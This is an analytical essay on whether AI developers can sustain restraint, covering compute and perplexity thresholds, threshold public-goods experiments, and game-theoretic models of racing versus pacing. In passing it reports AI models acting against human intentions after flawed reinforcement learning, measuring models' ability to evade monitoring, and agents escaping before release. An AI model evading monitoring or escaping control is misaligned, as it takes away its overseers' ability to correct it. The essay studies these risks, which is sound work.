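The example so far has assumed that the number of developers stays at five. If restraint lasts for years, others may become able to do the work the original five have given up. Suppose one more developer becomes capable at the start of each year after the first, joins the agreement at once and is as reliable as the rest. The chance that nobody resumes in five years then falls from 37% to 24%. If the newcomers don't join, the required number of abstainers can no longer be reached.

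Better algorithms allow newcomers to enter, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Suppose the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and many more organisations can afford 10²⁵ operations than 10²⁶.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone may miss some capable models.

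A treaty that monitored only runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have left out much of the work it was meant to cover. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish algorithmic progress because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. If smaller clusters are enough, the plan has less time than its supporters thought. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold may still cover the most advanced models.

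The figure also covers only the training of each model. Developers use a great deal of computing power on experiments before it, and McCandlish himself says computing power remains an important foundation for AI research. A cap on all the computing power a company uses for research, which Lifland favours, might therefore hold for longer than a cap on single training runs, but it would be harder to check.

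### A limit on perplexity

Developers could limit how well a model performs instead of what goes into it. In November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over text it wasn't trained on, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

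Measuring perplexity deals with part of the problem of the moving threshold. If a better algorithm lets a small company train a model as good as last year's best, the model's perplexity will reveal this even though the company's computing power won't. For this reason, a commentator at METR quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thought perplexity much better than computing power alone, while doubting that it was exactly the right measure for pacing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

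Developers would agree on common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the two men did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

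Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to the measure. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his examples, which use Anthropic's own scores for overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

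Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

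The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests, since Pachocki had proposed limits based on other measurements as well as loss. The choice of measure still involves a trade-off, because perplexity gives a stable scale but misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Kaplan's additions reflect the danger more closely, but developers would have to agree on how to measure them and keep the tests up to date.

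*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, whose trained weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a fixed perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models. The result still poses a problem for OpenAI's plan, in which developers relax the limits as safety methods improve. A fixed perplexity limit becomes less strict over time whether or not safety has improved, so developers would have to keep tightening it to maintain the same level of restraint.

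The choice of measure also affects how many developers count as abstainers. A company that respects a perplexity limit while putting all its effort into reinforcement learning might consider itself an abstainer even though its rivals think it is still racing. Until developers agree on the measure, they can't tell whether they have reached *k*.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

Developers also don't know how capable a system must be before it is dangerous, so they can't know how much restraint is enough. Economists have tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation, using experiments designed with climate change in mind.

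In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, a "catastrophe" occurred and each member lost about €15. Before choosing, the students could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

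When the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. The other two failed because one member in each gave much less than promised. Half of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and they did no worse than the rest. In another 20 groups, the students knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Sixteen of these groups made catastrophe certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. The average group contribution was about 79 chips, compared with about 153 when the threshold was known.

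The students' incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine have given 15 chips each, the group reaches it only if the tenth student also gives 15. Those chips cost that student €6 and save €15. If the threshold is instead somewhere from 100 to 200 and the others have given 20 each, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. With the €0.05 that every chip pays each member, the student gets back €0.20 for €1. No individual therefore has a reason to buy the chip, although the group ought to, since its ten members together gain €2.

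In general, if *X* is the loss, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* what each chip pays every member, cooperation can sustain itself only when the range of possible thresholds is no wider than *X*/(*c* − *b*). Here that is 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to results from the first experiment, with ten groups for each range:

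| Possible thresholds | Average group contribution | Groups certain to be safe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 151 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 | 18% |

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe still had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group reached even the bottom of the range. Cooperation therefore broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, which is consistent with the predicted breaking point of 15.8.

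In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) gave groups of six students €40 each and ten rounds in which to contribute. If a group missed its threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was €120 always reached it. For other groups, the threshold was one of 13 amounts from €0 to €240, which were either equally likely or had odds that nobody in the room knew. Groups were generally less successful when the threshold was uncertain, and they did worst when the odds were unknown. Early and credible commitments helped.

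The danger point in AI most resembles the game with unknown odds, since researchers have no agreed range for it, let alone a probability for each value. But the experiments don't prove that developers will fail to cooperate, because cooperation can withstand a wider range of uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. The students stood to lose only about 15 times the price of an expensive chip. If a developer expects to lose 1,000 times as much in a catastrophe as it gives up by abstaining for another month, cooperation could withstand a range nearly 1,000 months wide, measured in total months of restraint across all developers.

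That argument works only for developers who believe the loss is real. The students all knew that missing the threshold would cost them money. Uncertainty about the size of that loss was harmless, but it never included the possibility of no loss. A developer who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous at all thinks the loss might be zero. The more a developer hopes to gain by resuming, the more it gives up with each further month of restraint, which narrows the range again.

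The results for pledges probably transfer better. As the range widened from a single value to 100 chips, the average proposal for the group rose from 152 to 166, while the average contribution halved. In a questionnaire, the students said they had used ambitious proposals and pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. When nobody knows where the danger point is, a company's public support for restraint is therefore weak evidence that it will abstain.

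Developers could respond by agreeing on a cautious limit, well short of where they think the danger might begin. Everybody would know where the limit was, but crossing it slightly would not cause the catastrophe. People would therefore have to penalize violations themselves, whereas with a known natural threshold, as Barrett put it in an earlier theoretical paper, nature itself enforces the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. The restrictions made joining in each country's interest as long as enough others joined.

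## When a developer's own interest keeps it from resuming

If exactly three of the five developers abstain each month, each of the three loses 125 by leaving. Restraint is then an equilibrium of the stage game (the choice the parties face in a single period, taken by itself), so it needs no penalties or record of past behaviour. This is probably the most valuable conclusion to carry over from provision-point models to AI.

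A developer's own interest is less certain to keep it from resuming if resuming would also put it ahead of its rivals, or if it can hope that the good will survive anyway.

### The price of resuming

Suppose three developers are abstaining and one of them considers resuming for a month. It would save 60, as before, and gain a prize, *g*, from being ahead, such as new customers, investment or military power for its country. Resuming would destroy the good with probability *q*. Abstaining is worth 185 to it, and resuming is worth 60 + *g* + 185(1 − *q*). It therefore keeps abstaining only if 185*q* ≥ 60 + *g*.

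This assumes that the developer keeps the prize even if the good is lost. That is reasonable if losing the good means a renewed race, in which the developer would have a head start. But if it means a catastrophe that spares nobody, the developer also loses the prize and the 60. Resuming is then worth (1 − *q*)(245 + *g*), and restraint holds if *q* is at least (60 + *g*)/(245 + *g*).

| Prize for resuming (*g*) | *q* needed if the developer keeps the prize | *q* needed if the catastrophe destroys the prize too |
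|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 125 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 400 | Restraint never holds | 0.71 |

If the developer would keep the prize even after a catastrophe, no danger is great enough to hold it back once the prize exceeds 125, but if the catastrophe would destroy the prize, a great enough danger will hold it back however large the prize is.

The limit of 125 on the prize assumes that the developer values the good at 185, as in the example. A developer that values the good at *V* keeps abstaining if *Vq* ≥ 60 + *g*, where *q* is the chance that its resumption destroys the good and *g* is the prize. If it would lose 10,000, it keeps abstaining despite a prize of 400, even when *q* is only 5%, because its expected loss of 500 exceeds 460.

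Developers that don't know the threshold will also put *q* below 1. If the three think two abstainers are as likely as not to be enough, *q* is 0.5. With the good worth 185, they will then keep abstaining only if the prize for resuming is at most 32.5.

A group that keeps a spare abstainer to guard against accidents gives up this protection. Suppose four developers abstain when three are enough, and each has a 1% chance of resuming by accident this month. If one of them resumes deliberately, that changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other three resumes too, so *q* is about 3%. That is far too low to deter anyone, even without a prize. The four could make each developer pivotal again by agreeing that all will resume if any one does, but a single accident would then end restraint.

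### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Many people who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma imply that this condition fails. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that with a model in which two sides each either build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. If neither builds, both get zero. If one builds, it gets *W* unless it loses control of its AI. It loses control with probability *p*, in which case everyone loses *D*.

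A side whose rival is pausing does better to pause too if *pD* is at least (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, if *p* is at least *W*/(*W* + *D*). A 10% risk is enough if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if doom is 99 times as bad. Above that level the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The post concludes that an agreement to pause would then, strictly speaking, need no enforcement once each side was sure the other would comply.

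The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a developer can't lose to a rival that is pausing. That harm matters only when the rival is building. If the developer then builds too, it has an even chance of winning and, in this model, adds nothing to the danger. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium at any risk short of certain doom. The same is true in the five-player game, where no player wants to abstain alone.

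Some company heads have described their preferences in terms that fit a stag hunt. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Both men could say this without committing themselves to anything. Their statements also concern a pause by everyone, so they don't show what either man would do if he could secretly continue.

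Other researchers disagree about which game this is. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values in their model and a coordination game for others. Their conditional answer seems better, since the game depends on values that nobody has measured.

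### Deterring a resumption by threatening to race

When the stage-game condition fails, developers can still deter one another by threatening to end their own restraint. With *q* = 0.5 and a prize of 400 that the developer keeps either way, resuming for a month is worth 60 + 400 + 92.5 = 552.5, which is 367.5 more than abstaining. If only that month counted, the developer would resume.

Now suppose the months continue indefinitely, and the other developers resume permanently as soon as they discover that one has resumed. With everyone racing, nobody is ahead and nobody gets the prize, so each developer receives 60 a month instead of 185. The first to resume gains 367.5 once and loses 125 every month afterwards. Whether that deters it depends on δ, the factor by which it discounts a payoff one month away. Restraint holds if 125δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 367.5, which requires δ to be at least about 0.75.

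If the others take three months to discover the resumption, the developer collects 552.5 in each of those months before they respond. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 367.5/492.5, so δ must be at least 0.91. Uncertain discovery has a similar effect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2026) proves an exact condition for such threats to work when cheating is detected only some of the time. If each month of cheating has a one-in-three chance of discovery, that condition requires a δ of about 0.90 here.

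Ordinary business impatience is well within these limits. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a monthly δ of about 0.992, so the threat would deter it even if its rivals took three years to discover the resumption. A developer discounts much more heavily if it expects the race to end soon. If it thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the race will end for some unrelated reason, its δ falls to about 0.89. The threat would then deter it if rivals took one month to discover the resumption, but not if they took three.

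The threat to resume also has to be credible, but developers that carry it out would be returning to work they consider dangerous. In the five-player game they would carry it out, because nobody gains by abstaining alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines this for two countries, using invented payoffs. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races while the other pauses, the racing country gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. The betrayed country then prefers to restart, because 1.0 is better than 0.6, even though restarting doubles the risk of catastrophe.

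But if a race between both countries carried more than about a 53% chance of catastrophe, with Gan's other numbers unchanged, the betrayed country would do better to stay paused. Its rival could foresee this and race without fear of a response. So a more dangerous race can make the threat of racing less believable. Forgiveness also weakens the threat. Once development resumes, every developer in the five-player game would be better off restoring restraint than racing forever, and a developer that expects its rivals to restore restraint eventually has less to fear from breaking it.

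### A lead that ends the contest

The threat of future racing does not deter a developer that expects to win before its rivals can respond. Suppose one month of secret work has a probability *w* of producing a decisive lead, after which the developer keeps receiving 552.5 a month and nobody can punish it. Otherwise, its rivals discover that it has resumed and everyone races. If *w* is above 125/492.5, or about 25%, the developer does better by resuming, however patient it is.

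*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two writers who believe AI is like this. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, so countries would be too tempted to break out of any treaty. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI, because a country can answer a nuclear strike with its own weapons, but once a rival has secretly built a working superintelligence, it is too late to start building one.

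Gan reaches a similar result for two countries of equal capability. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring deters a secret advance, because the advance immediately puts one country ahead. If only a lead of several months is decisive, monitoring can work, provided it gives the other country enough time to respond.

So the objection is right if a developer can build a lead quickly and rivals can never overtake it, but AI leads may not be like that. The leading American companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which suggests that ordinary leads aren't decisive. Those who expect AI to automate its own improvement think later leads will be different, and past leads can't show whether they're right.

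A decisive lead also does a developer no good if the AI that produced it is out of control. If the developer believes this is likely, the expected value of winning falls, and the stage-game condition may hold without any threat. The hardest developer to deter is one that expects both to win quickly and to keep control of its AI.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The examples so far treat the danger as a fixed number. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let it depend on how far AI is ahead of safety work. Their earlier paper assumed that a firm that stops can never restart. In the new paper a firm can pause and resume at any time, so the model fits continuing restraint much better.

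Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *s* between 0 and 1. A catastrophe can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

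Until then, a firm's profit is *e* raised to the power α*A* − β*B*, where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's and α is larger than β. A firm that advances raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, but both firms' profits rise if they advance together.

The paper compares two ways of playing, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, if the firms are level with each other, they race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed *s*, with no risk. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is best for itself, which often means waiting.

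Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and *s* = ½, from one of the paper's examples.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *s*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
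| From (1 − *s*)(α − β) to (1 − *s*)α | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *s*)α | Pacing, but not racing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard is below it, both earn more by racing, even allowing for the chance of disaster, so they have no reason to agree to pace. The upper cutoff is the growth that one firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. If the hazard is above it, a firm does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

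Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what its rival does. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.40 for every unit of initial profit if they both pace forever, and about 0.34 if they race. But a firm with a slight lead can't end the race by slowing down alone. If it paces until its rival draws level and then has to race, it gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once.

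A result from Fudenberg and Koh strongly supports the idea that self-interest can sustain restraint. They prove that, for a broad class of profit functions and as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when each firm prefers it to racing. Under these conditions there is no prisoner's dilemma, because both firms can see each other and have the same top speed. A firm that speeds up gains no lead over a rival that starts racing at the same moment, so there is no reward for resuming.

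Faster safety progress, higher risk and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress helps mainly by letting firms that pace along the threshold advance faster, so they give up less. But it doesn't solve the coordination problem. When the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

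If the firms start far above the threshold, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining in danger in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other values, level firms wait only if racing for the same length of time would raise their profits by no more than about 13%. So if AI is already well ahead of safety work, self-interest supports a pause only when safety can catch up quickly.

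The table covers firms that respond only to their current positions. When firms can also respond to past events, low risk still leads to permanent racing in every equilibrium, provided the firms discount the future heavily enough. The paper also gives an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. This limit holds in every equilibrium if the firms start level at the threshold, safety advances at more than half of full speed, and *r*, the rate at which firms discount the future, is above α. The proof relies on the fact that a firm can always pause and count on its rival to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin them both. This guarantees the firm a minimum payoff late in the game, which raises the payoff it can guarantee itself earlier.

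For some parameter values, pacing earns the firms less than taking turns at risky development, with each letting the other go ahead for a while. The firms care only about their own profits, and everyone else bears the extra risk.

Self-interest is also a limited safeguard more generally, because a catastrophe would deprive these firms of their future profits but harm the public far more. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took the public's losses into account. Firms that ignore those losses may rationally race at a level of risk that almost nobody outside the firm would accept.

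### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, during which a rival can't see a firm's new capability. A firm that switches from pacing to racing builds a head start before its rival responds, and keeps it because both firms then race at the same speed.

Pacing is still impossible if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and still possible at any lag if it is at or above the upper one. In between, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard and the example's other values, the paper's formula gives these limits:

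| Hazard | Largest profit gain from a hidden head start that pacing can withstand |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 84% |

A firm can therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, since this reassures its rival. The paper gives embedded evaluators, such as METR's, as an example. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

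In this version of the model, a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until its release. OpenAI's escaped agents showed that systems can be dangerous before release. Early danger would make secret racing somewhat less attractive, but developers can also profit early by using an unreleased system to build the next one.

In the model, both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is, which real developers don't. Fudenberg and Koh have shown that self-interest can sustain restraint among informed rivals that can observe each other clearly. They haven't estimated whether today's developers are in the range where it does.

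### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues asked in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) whether two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, each state either races or pauses. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The main variable is the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The other variables are the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

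For two evenly matched states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these ranges for the cost of losing control:

| Assumptions | Both race | Racing and pausing are both stable | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, little uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

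Roussel and colleagues call these three ranges Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. The pattern resembles Fudenberg and Koh's, although the models differ in almost every detail. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains another version of the pattern. If players must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, only unsafe play is stable below a maximum risk of about 52%, both are stable from there to 92%, and only safe play is stable above that.

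A large gap between the states produces a fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose that, in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win, the leader pauses and the other state races. The leader has a good chance of winning anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, but the other state has little chance of winning unless it takes that risk. A rule based only on the leader's willingness to pause would not account for the other state's incentive to race.

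The pause in the paper isn't quite restraint, however, because the contest continues and one of the pausing states eventually wins it with no risk of losing control. That outcome makes pausing look better than it would if safety took decades or never came. The game is also played only once, so neither state has to decide again later. The paper shows that a moratorium needn't conflict with a state's self-interest, but not that states would keep to one.

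Roussel and colleagues also argue that the conditions may be getting closer to being met, because concern about losing control has grown among experts, the public and governments since 2023. Their evidence includes open letters, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. These show that people take the danger more seriously, but a government can found a safety institute and still value winning above avoiding the risk.

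### Why Dasdan finds that everyone accelerates

The first version of Dasdan's paper, from December 2025, concluded that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. It compared AI with overgrazed commons, arms races and long working hours, and argued that all are "structural tragedies". The revised version, from November 2026, corrects the main theorem and makes the conclusion conditional.

Dasdan's result depends mainly on two conditions: accelerating is better for each developer whatever the others do, and everyone prefers universal restraint to universal acceleration. If both hold, everyone accelerates and regrets it. In the five-player game, the first condition holds exactly when 185*q* is less than 60 + *g*. Dasdan assumes that this condition holds, whereas the other papers try to work out whether it does.

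Dasdan's reasons for the assumption are informal. If rivals hold back, a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market, and if rivals accelerate, a developer that holds back may not survive. Dasdan says in the revised paper that these reasons make the condition plausible but do not establish it.

The argument also contains a tension. To show that even a likely winner should prefer universal restraint, Dasdan argues that an unsafe AI threatens the winner as much as anyone, and that winning could have a negative expected value. But if winning is that dangerous, a developer whose rivals are all abstaining may have no reason to accelerate, in which case universal restraint is also an equilibrium.

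Both conditions can hold if racing alone is much safer than racing against others. In Gan's example, a lone racer faces a 20% chance of catastrophe and gains full control, while two racers face a 40% chance and share control. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. If the lone racer's risk were above 34% and the other numbers stayed the same, the game would be a stag hunt.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. One firm racing alone creates as much hazard as two racing together, so a firm can't escape the danger by leaving its rival behind. Much of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic papers stems from this assumption. Dasdan's view is more plausible if competition makes a race more dangerous by pushing developers to skip tests. Fudenberg and Koh's is more plausible if the main danger is that nobody knows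 how to control a sufficiently advanced system, since a lone racer would still face nearly all of that danger.

A developer may also race to achieve artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for that developer. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms do this above a critical market size. This can happen because a firm that holds back would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused.

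### Developers that think the risk is small

Developers act on the risk they perceive. In a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states with little uncertainty, a state that accepts Roussel and colleagues' risk figure of 15% pauses alongside its rival if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. A state that expects the same gain in speed but puts the risk at 5% pauses only if losing control is at least 6.8 times as bad. At 1%, the threshold rises to 38 times.

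The 15% is itself a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Such answers show widespread concern, but they don't measure the risk a particular state would take by racing, or how large its leaders believe that risk to be.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers whether racing is in AI leaders' own interest. Amodei and Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover, and Altman and Hassabis have said that the risk isn't zero. The post calculates that a 10% risk is enough to make racing not worthwhile if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. A commenter objected that leaders might value winning far more than this assumes. Someone who believes that superintelligence could end ageing may expect to die during a long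 delay, and accept a considerable risk to avoid it.

Here too, restraint depends on the most optimistic developer. If two of the three abstainers put *q* at 0.9 and the third puts it at 0.2, the third resumes even without a prize. Dasdan recognises a version of this problem. The argument rests on two claims, and Dasdan considers the claim that actors take catastrophic risk into account the more tenuous. If actors ignore that risk, they may still waste money on a race, but they might not all prefer restraint.

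Developers also have to judge whether their rivals share their view. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each of two firms either acts rationally or never stops. If a firm thinks its rival is very unlikely to be rational, both race until disaster. With moderate confidence that the rival is rational, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high confidence, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

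When the danger is great, firms may need very little trust to coordinate on stopping. In the paper's numerical example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, and firms can coordinate on stopping even if each gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. At that level of trust, however, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse. Each firm is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and quicker news reduces what a firm loses by waiting. It becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first and rely on its rival to follow only when news travels faster still.

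In that model, one proof that a rival has stopped is enough, because stopping is permanent. Under continuing restraint, a rival could resume, so developers need fresh proof for as long as the restraint lasts.

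## Experiments on creating a shared good and on keeping one

Developers could see restraint as giving something up for a common good or as leaving alone a good they already have. If payoffs alone decided whether they abstain, this difference wouldn't matter. Economists have tested whether it matters to people by presenting the same game in two ways. In the *creating frame*, players can give towards a good that doesn't exist yet, while in the *maintaining frame*, they can take from a good that already exists.

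The original five-player game uses the creating frame. In the maintaining frame, all five contributions start in a common pool. Each player may take out 60, and the good survives if no more than two players do. Leaving the money in pays the same as contributing in the original game, and taking it out pays the same as not contributing, so both frames have the same equilibria.

Developers that are racing would first have to create restraint and then maintain it. Most of the experiments on shared goods found that people cooperate less when they have to maintain one than when they have to create one. There are reasons to expect the opposite, because people tend to value things more once they own them. Bougherara, Denant-Boèmont and Masclet (2007), in *Creating vs. Maintaining Threshold Public Goods in Conservation Policies*, cite a study in which owners of coffee mugs asked about twice as much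 for them as other people would pay.

### Similar at first, then apart

Sonnemans, Schram and Offerman (1998), in *Public good provision and public bad prevention*, had fixed groups of five play the game with these payoffs for 20 rounds. Players behaved much the same in both frames for about five rounds. Then a growing gap opened because groups in the maintaining frame lost the good more and more often. Overall, players contributed about 51% of the time in the creating frame and 40% in the maintaining frame, where leaving the money in counts as contributing.

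The researchers also built a simple learning model that reproduced this pattern and ran it past the twentieth round. In the maintaining frame, the simulated groups typically ended up losing the good every time. A shorter experiment would have missed the difference, so a few successful rounds are weak evidence that a group can keep a good.

Cartwright and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 people in Britain and 120 in China, again in fixed groups of five with a threshold of three. A contribution cost 6, and the good was worth either 13 or 31 to each player. Everyone played 20 rounds at one value, then joined a new group for 20 rounds at the other, always in the same frame. The groups reached the threshold in these shares of rounds:

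| Value of the good | Country | Creating | Maintaining | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Britain | 83.3% | 63.3% | 20.0 |
| 31 | China | 94.2% | 87.5% | 6.7 |
| 31 | Both | 90.6% | 79.4% | 11.2 |
| 13 | Britain | 63.3% | 42.5% | 20.8 |
| 13 | China | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| 13 | Both | 64.7% | 42.2% | 22.5 |

Groups creating a shared good succeeded more often than groups keeping one in every comparison. With the Chinese and British results combined, the gap was twice as large at the lower value, where the good was worth little more than double its cost, as at the higher value. The researchers had predicted this difference, but it comes almost entirely from China, and the British gap hardly changed. Each value was tested with only 36 groups. When the researchers compared group averages, the gap was marginally significant at the lower value and not significant at the higher one.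 Their regressions, which use every round, give stronger results.

The maintaining groups kept the good in about four out of five rounds when it was valuable, and in two out of five when it wasn't.

### When everyone has to leave the good alone

A threshold of three lets two of the five players take their money without destroying the good. Bougherara and colleagues varied how much slack the group had. They put people in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens per person, and set a threshold of 28, 60 or all 80 tokens, or none. Once a group reached its threshold, every token in the pool paid each member 0.4. The same people played 15 rounds in each frame, half of them starting with one frame and half with the other. On average, groups contributed the following:

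| Threshold | Creating | Maintaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 22.9 |
| 28 tokens | 32.2 | 26.0 |
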